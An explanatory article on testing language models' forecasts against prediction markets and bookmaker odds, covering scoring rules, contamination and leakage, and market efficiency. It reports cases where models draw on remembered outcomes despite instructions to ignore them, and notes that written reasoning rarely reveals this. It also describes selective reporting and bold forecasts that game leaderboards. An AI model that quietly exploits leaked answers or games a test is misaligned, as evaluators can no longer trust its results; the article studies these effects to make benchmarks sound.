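# Testing AI models against betting and prediction markets

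## What it means to test a model against a market

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can estimate the probability of a future event. Researchers test this ability by asking a model about an election, an interest-rate decision or a football match, recording its answer and waiting for the result. People bet money on many of the same events, so researchers can also compare the model's forecast with the probability implied by the betting odds. The odds are a demanding standard because bettors have a financial reason to correct any that look wrong.

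Suppose a model gives the home side a 55% chance of winning a match, the betting odds imply 50%, and the home side wins. The model scores better because it gave the actual outcome a higher probability, but the result is very weak evidence that 55% was the better estimate. A home win is only 1.1 times as likely if the true chance is 55% as if it is 50%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the model's figure about a 52% chance of being right.

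Real tests consist of many such cases. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches, each about 24 hours before kickoff. Before Brazil played Norway in the round of 16, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, Norway 20% and a draw 25%, and bet an imaginary $40 on Brazil. Norway won 2–1. The forecast may still have been good, since outcomes with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

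### From prices to probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, where people trade contracts on events. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, a "No" contract pays $1 if it does not, and the losing contract pays nothing. In an example from Kalshi's *How to read probabilities*, a buyer pays 25 cents for a Yes contract and stands to gain 75. The purchase breaks even in the long run only if such events happen a quarter of the time, so the price can be read as a probability of 25%. The Yes and No prices should add up to $1, but fees, thin trading and the gap between buying and selling prices can push the total slightly off. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales the two prices to add up to one before treating the market as a forecaster.

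Bookmakers quote odds instead. Decimal odds are the number by which a winning stake is multiplied: as *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) illustrates, £10 at odds of 2 returns £20, the original £10 included. Dividing 1 by the odds gives a raw probability. For a football match there are three outcomes to price, and the raw probabilities add up to more than 100%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, also called the overround or vig. A typical set of odds might look like this:

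| Outcome | Decimal odds | 1 ÷ odds | Margin removed in proportion | Margin removed by the power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.90 | 52.6% | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| Draw | 3.50 | 28.6% | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Away win | 4.20 | 23.8% | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Total | | 105.0% | 100% | 100% |

The margin here is 5%, the same as the average Ding and colleagues found in their World Cup odds. The usual way to remove it is to divide each raw probability by the total, here 1.05, which gives the implied probability.

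*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) points out that this proportional method assumes bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome (4.8% in the example). In practice they tend to lose less on favourites than on outsiders, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. The power method allows for this by raising all the raw probabilities to the same power, chosen to bring the total to 100%, which takes proportionally more from the outsiders. Shin's method treats the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information. Goto and colleagues checked the assumptions behind all of these methods against 90,014 football matches and found little support for them. Their own formula converted the odds more accurately for most of the five bookmakers in the data.

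The choice of method matters when the model and the market disagree only slightly. In the table, it changes the home side's probability by 0.9 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the gap between the model's 55% and the market's 50%.

### Questions whose answers no model has learned

A model learns from text that ends at some date, called its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the model's release date as 1 September 2026 and its training cutoff as June 2026. The 2026 World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July, so the model may have learned some of the group-stage results in training, but not the result of the final.

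A test is contaminated when the model has learned, or can look up, the answers or strong hints of them. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked today who will win the 2022 World Cup. The model names Argentina with near-certainty because its training data contains reports written after the tournament, so its answer is not evidence that it can forecast.

A fixed list of questions goes out of date because each new generation of models has a later training cutoff, so events that were in the future for last year's models are in the past for this year's. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) notes that published cutoffs are estimates, that later stages of training can bring in more recent knowledge, and that developers have a financial motive to tune their models to a known test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka,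 Goel and colleagues, 2025) also treats stated cutoffs as only a guideline, and recommends using a model's release date instead, as the safer choice. Questions about future events avoid the problem of memorised answers. As Haifeng Xu, whose team built the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, told the University of Chicago, "You can't memorize tomorrow's news, because it hasn't happened yet." A model with a search engine can still find hints, including other people's forecasts.

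Researchers moved gradually from fixed sets of questions to live ones. ForecastQA, a set of 10,392 multiple-choice questions published in 2021, was one of the first forecasting tests for language models, and the models of that time did much worse than people. Other fixed sets followed, including Autocast in 2022, which took its questions from forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench instead draws 1,000 questions every two weeks from a bank that grows nightly. In its first round, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) clearly beat the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now several generations old. Prophet Arena, described by Yang and colleagues, began taking questions daily from live prediction markets in 2025. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave models real money to trade with, and several research groups used the 2026 World Cup as a test.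 In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) began saving search results while questions were still open, so that later models could work from the same evidence.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common score is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In the opening example, the model's 55% scores (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 if the home side wins and 0.55² = 0.3025 if it does not. The market's 50% scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the score over all the questions in a test.

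Counting correct picks ignores how confident each forecast was. Yang and colleagues imagine an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so they are right equally often, but Alice's average Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better). The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

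Readers comparing studies need to check which version of the score each one uses. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so his score ran from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, this gives exactly double the modern figure. Football studies often use the original version because a match has three outcomes. On that version, the forecast for Brazil against Norway scores 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80² = 1.005, and would have scored 0.305 if Brazil had won. Giving each outcome one third scores 0.667 whatever happens. So a World Cup score of 0.47 does not show worse forecasting than a score of 0.19 on yes-or-no questions.

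The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Most studies report its negative, called log loss, for which lower is again better. If an event happens, a 55% forecast has a log loss of 0.60 and a 50% forecast has a log loss of 0.69. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their log losses are 3.0 and 4.6. A forecaster who gave the event a 0% chance would have an infinite log loss.

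Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 events and about 70 of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. Researchers usually sort forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 70%, and average the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies to get the expected calibration error.

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. Brier's paper gives ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19.

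### Designs that reports often mix

News stories and papers describe quite different exercises as "AI against the betting market", and some of the differences change what a good result means.

In a live test, researchers record forecasts before the outcome exists. In a replay test, or backtest, they ask the model about past events and give it only information from before the outcome. Ye and colleagues, for example, took resolved Polymarket questions, let the models read only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, and compared the forecasts with the market price on that date. A replay gives results at once, and researchers can repeat it with other models. But they have to reconstruct what was known at the time and keep later information out, which a live test does not require. In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues combine the two approaches by collecting evidence live and replaying it once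 the outcomes are known.

To bet, a model has to do more than forecast. It also has to choose which prices to take and how much to stake. Kelly staking, a formula for maximising long-run growth, is a standard guide to the size of stakes. The money may be virtual or real. With virtual money, the researchers decide which price each bet gets, and a bettor may not have been able to get that price at the time. For the World Cup's knockout matches, Ding and colleagues settled bets at the bookmakers' opening odds, although the models made their forecasts about a day before kickoff. With real money, a buyer needs a seller at the current price and has to pay fees.

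The models may also know the price. If the question includes it, a model can match the market by copying it, so the test is whether the model can improve on that price. Hiding the price tests the model's own judgement, but only if the model cannot find it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues did not supply the odds but allowed web searches, and one of their four models cited the market in every forecast. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, stored their models' forecasts in a public, timestamped record before each match. They told the models not to use odds but did not block betting sites. Tao and colleagues filtered out search results that showed the question's market price.

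| Test | Timing | Task | Money | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Live | Forecasts and bets | Virtual | Not supplied, but open to search |
| Varghese and colleagues | Live | Forecasts of exact scores | None | Forbidden by instruction |
| Yang and colleagues | Live | Forecasts, which the researchers turned into bets | Virtual | Shown |
| *Prediction Arena* | Live | Trading | Real | Shown |
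| Ye and colleagues | Replay | Forecasts | None | Not supplied |
| Tao and colleagues | Replay of evidence saved live | Forecasts | None | Filtered out |

### Forecasting well, matching the price and beating it

A model forecasts well if it clearly beats someone who knows nothing about the individual questions. That person could answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, or use the base rate, the share of all such questions that end in "Yes". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the base-rate comparison on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without giving the models market prices or a search engine. Success in such a test shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not whether it has as much as the bettors.

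A model matches the price if it scores about as well as the market on the same questions at the same time. To beat the price, it must score better than the market or make a profit after the margin and fees, in either case by more than luck would explain.

Yang and colleagues found that a model can forecast about as well as a market and still lose money betting against it. On 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with an uncertainty of 0.006 either way. The researchers had shown GPT-5 the market price. But a $1 bet on every question, each time on the side that GPT-5 rated more highly than the market did, would have returned about 94 cents on average, a loss of 6%. Even the top of the uncertainty range was below a dollar. A forecaster can score well by staying close to the price, yet lose money because it isn't right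 often enough when it disagrees with the price. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats the same contrast between forecasting and betting as a reason to have separate software size bets and control risk.

Single successes are poor evidence for the strongest claim. The University of Chicago's article on Prophet Arena describes a match where OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning while the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. This is better evidence than the home win in the opening example, because the win was 2.7 times as likely under the model's forecast as under the market's. But even if the market is exactly right, a team with an 11% chance wins about one time in nine, and a benchmark that covers more than a thousand events will produce some wins like this for almost any forecaster.

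## How questions about the future prevent leaks, and how leaks return

### The argument for live tests

A model cannot copy the answer in a live test if three conditions hold. The outcome must not exist yet when the researchers record the forecast. The model must draw only on its weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) and on the documents it reads while answering, and both must date from before the recording. Nobody may change the forecast afterwards.

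A live test does not rely on the model's stated training cutoff to prevent leaks, because the events in its questions have not happened yet. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes the stated cutoff as a statement about training, not an independent check. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o that had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

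The first premise can also be weaker than it sounds, because the answer only has to be not yet public. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes LiveMacroEval, in which models estimate economic indicators before the official release. The period being measured may already be over, so in a sense the figure exists, but the model cannot look it up.

A live test therefore rules out the possibility that a model scored well because it knew the result. The model may still have copied the odds or another forecaster, or it may have been lucky. The researchers may also have made many sets of forecasts and reported the best.

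### Results the model remembers

In a replay, the most direct leak is the model's own memory.

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (models that can run programs and take actions) bet on matches in a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The season had ended before the training cutoff of every model tested. The researchers blocked internet access but could not remove what the models had learned in training, so they told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not their intuition. They warned that they would ban any agent that disobeyed and wipe out its bankroll.

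When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached Burnley's home match against Manchester City, it wrote in its reasoning, "I know the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away". It added that this pointed to bets on an away win and a high number of goals. Both bets would have won, since the test offered one on more than 2.5 goals. The agent then wrote that it had to base its decisions on a reliable model, and it followed its statistical model's recommendations instead.

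Grady and colleagues believe their instruction was sufficient. A cheating agent would have to keep adjusting its strategy to fit the results it remembered, and they saw no such adjustments in the records. Every model also lost money on average, which would be odd if it were making good use of remembered scores. These are good reasons to doubt large-scale cheating, but they give less reason to rule out a weaker influence that never appears in the written reasoning. The researchers learned about the Burnley recollection only because the agent wrote it down.

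In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work by putting 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to nine models. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions, whose answers they had probably seen. Telling the models to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

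Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the imposed date. Yet the remaining gap in their Brier scores was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their economic forecasts hardly ever mentioned later events, but the researchers still suspected that the forecasts drew on them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, despite instructions to respect a historical date.

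The 52% figure should be treated with some caution because the two groups contained different questions. As a check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, the two models did about equally well, so general ability does not explain the difference.

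But newer training data also contains more background, which helps a model even if it has never seen the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Relative to human forecasts, four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A drop in accuracy over time is therefore not proof of contamination.

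They also prove that steady scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a test is free of leaks. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found no sharp drop at the cutoff on its 3,000 Polymarket questions, but its "post-cutoff" group begins on 30 June 2025, which is earlier than the cutoffs it lists for three of its four Claude models. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that memory made no difference.

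### How much a faint memory helps

Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's score. Suppose that without the memory, the model would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the Brier score, so moving it just 30% of the way removes 51%.

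Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. The two sets of documents were the same except that only one set stated the outcomes. Training on one document that stated a question's outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. Leaks helped most on the hardest questions, where a good forecast would be most impressive. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

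The researchers then looked for leaks in models already in use by checking for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, so a sudden change would suggest that a model remembered outcomes from before the cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 when compared with live forecasts by related models. The researchers found no significant jump for the other leading models, but the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

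Memory also distorts comparisons between models, because newer models have seen more of the answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the full set of 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the large commercial models' average forecast. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference was 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. The exact ranks are uncertain with so few questions, but a large part of the commercial models' apparent lead came from the older questions.

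### Facts about a whole season

An AI model can benefit from remembering the overall pattern of a season, even if it remembers no single match. The 2023–24 Premier League season was unusually high-scoring, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and it had 82 draws when 97 would have been normal. As Grady and colleagues explain, statistical models of football usually include an adjustment that raises the probability of a draw. An AI model that remembered the high scores could leave out this adjustment and then find reasons to bet against draws all season.

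This would be harder to detect than the Burnley recollection, because the agent would never have to mention a result and leaving out an adjustment is an ordinary modelling choice. The same can happen outside sport. A model that remembers who won an election has useful information about later appointments, laws and trade disputes, even if it has never read about them.

### Search results from after the event

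A model that doesn't remember an answer may still find it with a search engine. Researchers who run replays usually limit the search to pages dated before a cutoff, but the dates are unreliable. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles carry new sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched pages from January to September 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize.

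Even a correctly dated page can be a hint if the search engine ranks it using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

To measure the effect of these leaks directly, Tao and colleagues saved the results that commercial search services returned while questions on Polymarket and Kalshi were still open. After the questions had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions, with each service's date filter on. A language model then judged which results contained later information and whether those results came close to stating the outcome. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the different sets of results.

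| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with outcome all but stated | Gemini's Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

Gemini would have looked like an extraordinary forecaster with Exa's filtered results, but it did only somewhat better than always answering 50% when it used the results saved live.

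More careful systems leak less. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and estimates that about 1.65% of its search results revealed information from after the intended date. The team used a language model to flag suspicious results and checked 502 search records by hand. Those records contained 25 real leaks, nine of which the language model had missed.

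A leak rate of 1.65% of search results can affect a much larger share of forecasts, because one forecast can draw on many results. If a system read 50 results for each question and the leaks were independent, about 56% of forecasts would involve at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share would be lower. Readers still need to know what share of forecasts a leak could have affected, as well as what share of search results contained one.

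### Questions that give away the answer

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test hints at its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", written in 2021. Researchers who use it in a replay in 2025 must already know the answer, which can only be "no" because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that detects it is in a replay can work this out without any information about the Queen's health.

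They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

Answers can also leak when researchers write questions from old news articles. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought of asking this beforehand, so the question suggests that something like it happened. Researchers try to balance such datasets by adding altered questions with the opposite answer. Even so, simple programs answered more than 80% of the questions in this dataset correctly by only looking for patterns in them.

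### Repairs

Researchers have several ways to reduce these leaks, and each deals with a different one.

Hindcast, the replay test by Ye and colleagues, replaces the live web with a frozen collection of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from monthly archives. The researchers set the cutoff for each Polymarket question at the day before the market closed, but no later than 31 January 2026, when the archive ends. Most of the markets closed after that date, and the median gap between cutoff and close was 23 days. Each time the model requests a document, the database checks the posting date and withholds anything posted on or after the cutoff.

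This deals with edited and misdated pages but not with what a model remembers from training, so the researchers tested only models older than the questions. It also does not prevent bias in the choice of questions. To find markets discussed on Reddit, they used a program that had been given the outcomes and searched for posts supporting the correct answer. They kept 216 markets for which it rated the evidence strong. This probably made searching look more useful than it would be on an ordinary selection of questions.

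ForecastGym, by Tao and colleagues, collects its evidence before the outcomes are known. The first batch opened on 14 September 2026 with 150 questions. Every two days, until the event began or the question closed, the researchers sent queries to four search services and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, models without web access read the stored results in order and made a forecast at each step. Anything a search returned while the question was open must have been available then, regardless of the date on the page.

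Researchers who reuse the stored evidence cannot try a new search query, because nobody saved its results at the time. The stored evidence also cannot stop a model from remembering outcomes from its training data, so the rules allow a model to compete only on batches that opened after its release. The September 2026 batch will therefore be of little use for ranking models released in 2027.

Comparing a model with the market is fairer when the market price dates from the model's training cutoff. If a model's knowledge ends in August and the price comes from December, the price reflects four more months of news. Douven therefore looked up the price of each question at each model's cutoff. The models still did worse, with Brier scores between 1.6 and 2.6 times the market's. For markets with no trades before the cutoff, he had to use the opening price, which could date from after the cutoff.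 Excluding these markets did not change the conclusion.

Finally, readers need to know that the researchers made the forecasts before the event. The researchers can show this by posting the forecasts in a timestamped public record, as Varghese and colleagues did for the World Cup. However, this lets other people copy the forecasts or trade on them.

A commit-and-reveal scheme avoids this. The researchers put all their forecasts in a file, add a long random string, and run the file through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code. They publish only the code. After the event they publish the file, and anyone can run the same formula and check that the codes match. A match shows that no forecast was changed, because finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Without the random string, someone could uncover a short forecast early by computing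 the code for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

The scheme proves that the forecasts existed in time and that nobody changed them, but not that they were the only ones. Someone could commit to opposite forecasts in separate files and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right. To prevent this, researchers should announce beforehand how many sets of forecasts they will make, and later reveal them all.

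### Weaknesses that live tests keep

A live test can run for months, and the model may change in that time. Paleka and colleagues note that most developers keep the weights of a released version fixed. But developers can still change the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. For a model with a November 2024 cutoff, the system prompt in Anthropic's chat app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. Forecasts made before and after such a change come from different systems, although the change does not leak the outcome of a future event. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a fixed version through the developer's programming interface and recording its exact name.

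Some events are already partly decided when researchers ask about them. In the table above, even the search results saved live almost stated the outcome for 10% of the questions. Some of these cases were false alarms by the language model that judged the results, but most involved facts that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold in the question. A model can score very well on such questions by reading the news. The market price usually reflects the same news, so it is still fair to compare the model with the price at that moment, but not with 50%. Tao and colleagues also leave out markets that are priced below 10% or above 90%, or that close within 48 hours.

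The official outcome can be wrong or disputed. Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets in ways that users considered mistaken, and automated systems that settle questions also make errors. Paleka and colleagues point out that such errors affect the best strategy under the log score. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, even a forecaster who is certain of an answer should say 98%, because a forecast of 100% would eventually receive an infinite penalty. Excluding disputed questions helps if researchers set the exclusion rule before they see the scores.

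Selective reporting is probably the most serious weakness, because readers can't detect it from a single report. If twenty equally good systems enter a test and luck affects each one independently, the best score will on average be almost two standard errors better than their skill justifies (the standard error is the typical effect of luck on a score). Forecasts of the same events are rarely independent, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A company that enters many versions of a model and publicises the winner benefits in the same way, even if every forecast was live.

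Bold forecasts increase the chance of coming first. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, many questions about 2025 depend on who wins the 2024 US election. An honest forecaster allows for both results, while one who treats either result as certain does very badly half the time and very well the other half, and so is more likely to top the ranking. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to aiming for the best chance of winning rather than the most accurate answers. Testing the same system over several separate periods makes this strategy less effective, but each new period adds another wait.

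### Slow and clean, or fast and leaky

The main drawback of a live test is that it is slow. A Premier League season takes about nine months, while an agent in a replay can go through all 120 matchdays in one run. By the time a live test of that length ends, the developer may have released a newer model. A replay also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the search engine, and run it again, which is impossible in a live test.

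Most leaks make a model look better, so a poor result in a replay is more trustworthy than a good one. The models in KellyBench lost money even though they may have remembered some of the results, and they would probably not have done better without those memories. If they had made a profit, it would have been impossible to tell how much of it came from skill rather than memory.

Replays are therefore useful for developing a forecasting system and finding its faults, and they can give a rough ranking of models when the same leaks affect all of them. A claim that a model beats the market needs a live test, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live trials on prediction markets for final claims like this. Grady and colleagues plan to add a live version of their football test once models start to do well in the replay.

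## What a market price contains and how hard it is to beat

A live test keeps leaked answers out of a model's forecasts, but what the result means also depends on how good the price is. A model might beat the price in a market with a handful of careless bettors by correcting an obvious mistake, but traders in a busy market have usually corrected such mistakes by the time an event is about to start.

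### How trading moves information into a price

In May 2025, people on Kalshi were betting on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers at one point six days before the official release. A Yes contract cost 32 cents, and the highest bid was 28 cents. Someone who put the chance at 40% could buy at 32 cents and expect to gain 8 cents per contract before fees. But only $33.60 worth was available at that price, and the next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises until buying no longer looks worthwhile. Other people then see the higher price, even if they never learn why the buyer was confident.

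News can move a price quickly. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a contract that the exchange Tradesports listed in 2003 on whether Admiral John Poindexter, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA, would lose his post by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. On 31 July, reports cited Pentagon insiders who expected a resignation, and the price jumped to around 80% within minutes, hours before the news was widely known. It drifted back towards 50% as August passed without a departure, then closed at 96% on the day Poindexter wrote a letter of resignation.

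In an efficient market, the price is the best available forecast, and nobody can improve on it by adding polls or other available information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that not every trader has to be rational for this to hold, as long as rational traders make the trades that set the price. They also doubt that prediction markets are literally efficient. Traders can act only on the conclusions they have drawn, so a model that draws better ones from the same news could beat the price.

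A small group of traders may set the price. In a working paper summarised by The Jerusalem Post, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues analysed $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025. They found that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement towards correct prices, and that these traders tended to react first to news. A model tested against the price is therefore being compared more with these traders than with the average bettor.

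### How accurate prices are

The best-known early evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa where people bet on US elections. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a 2001 review by Berg, Forsythe, Nelson and Rietz, which found that the exchange's prices had outperformed large polling organisations. In the last week before the four presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, the prices missed the two main parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup polls. Four elections are a small sample, and a poll measures current opinion rather than forecasting the result.

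Professional forecasters are harder for a market to beat. In its first year, a market on US economic data produced forecasts about as accurate as the average forecast of some 50 professionals. In the 2003 American football season, market prices did better than all but a dozen of the 3,000 people in an online forecasting contest.

More recent results are mostly favourable too. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and financial markets. They found that Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate were better than those of professional forecasters and interest-rate futures by a statistically significant margin, according to The Defiant's *Fed Research Finds Kalshi Markets Outperform Wall Street Surveys*. Slashdot's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Match or Beat Traditional Forecasting Tools For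 Macro Indicators* reports that the interest rate Kalshi rated most likely on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting has been correct every time since 2022, although the decision is often fairly predictable by then. For company earnings, City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that prediction markets picked the right outcome 78% of the time one day ahead, against 62% for analysts.

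Political markets have a more mixed record. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* describes a study by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of more than 2,500 markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. They found that 93% of markets on the exchange PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures are a fair comparison of the exchanges only if their questions were equally hard. But prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, so not all of those prices can have been the best available forecast.

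### Prices and average beliefs

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that traders' average belief about an event's chance could be very different from the market price, although people often describe a price of 60 cents as the crowd's belief that the event has a 60% chance. In his model, as Bürgi and colleagues summarise it, traders care only about expected profit and put all their money on whichever side looks better.

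At a price of 60 cents, every 60 cents bet on Yes is matched by 40 cents bet on No, so 60% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 60%. If they think it is just above 60% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief, weighted by money, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If instead the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers think the chance is just under 60%, the average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

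The width of this range depends on the assumption that traders risk everything. Steven Gjerstad replied that the price equals the average belief if traders' beliefs are spread symmetrically and they choose stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as in Kelly staking. Wolfers and Zitzewitz separately made the same reply in a later paper. He and Treich later found that the equality does not hold for the other attitudes to risk in the same standard family. The price is therefore only an approximate guide to average opinion.

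When testing a model, it matters more whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time. Researchers can check this by comparing prices with outcomes, without knowing what any trader believed.

### Known errors in prices

Such checks show several recurring errors, including the favourite–longshot bias, which also affects bookmakers' odds. Bürgi and colleagues found it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost buyers over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Small errors in probability produce these large percentage losses. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, the price is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their stakes before fees.

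The evidence for a favorite–longshot bias on Polymarket depends on how researchers average the results. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost 19% of the money they spent, with an uncertainty range from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss was 6% when every market counted equally, and it became a 4% gain when the researchers grouped related markets into events and counted every event equally. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sport, the subject of many tests of AI models.

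*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), which analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that the accuracy of prices varied by subject. Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents about a week before the outcome had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Sports prices were close to correct in the final two days, and short-term weather prices were too extreme. Le estimates that about half of the measured variation across subjects, time periods and trade sizes was noise, so the exact corrections are uncertain.

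Because of these biases, a model could beat political prices by moving every forecast away from 50%, without any special information about the events. To test whether a model's forecasts contain such information, researchers need to compare them with prices corrected for the known bias.

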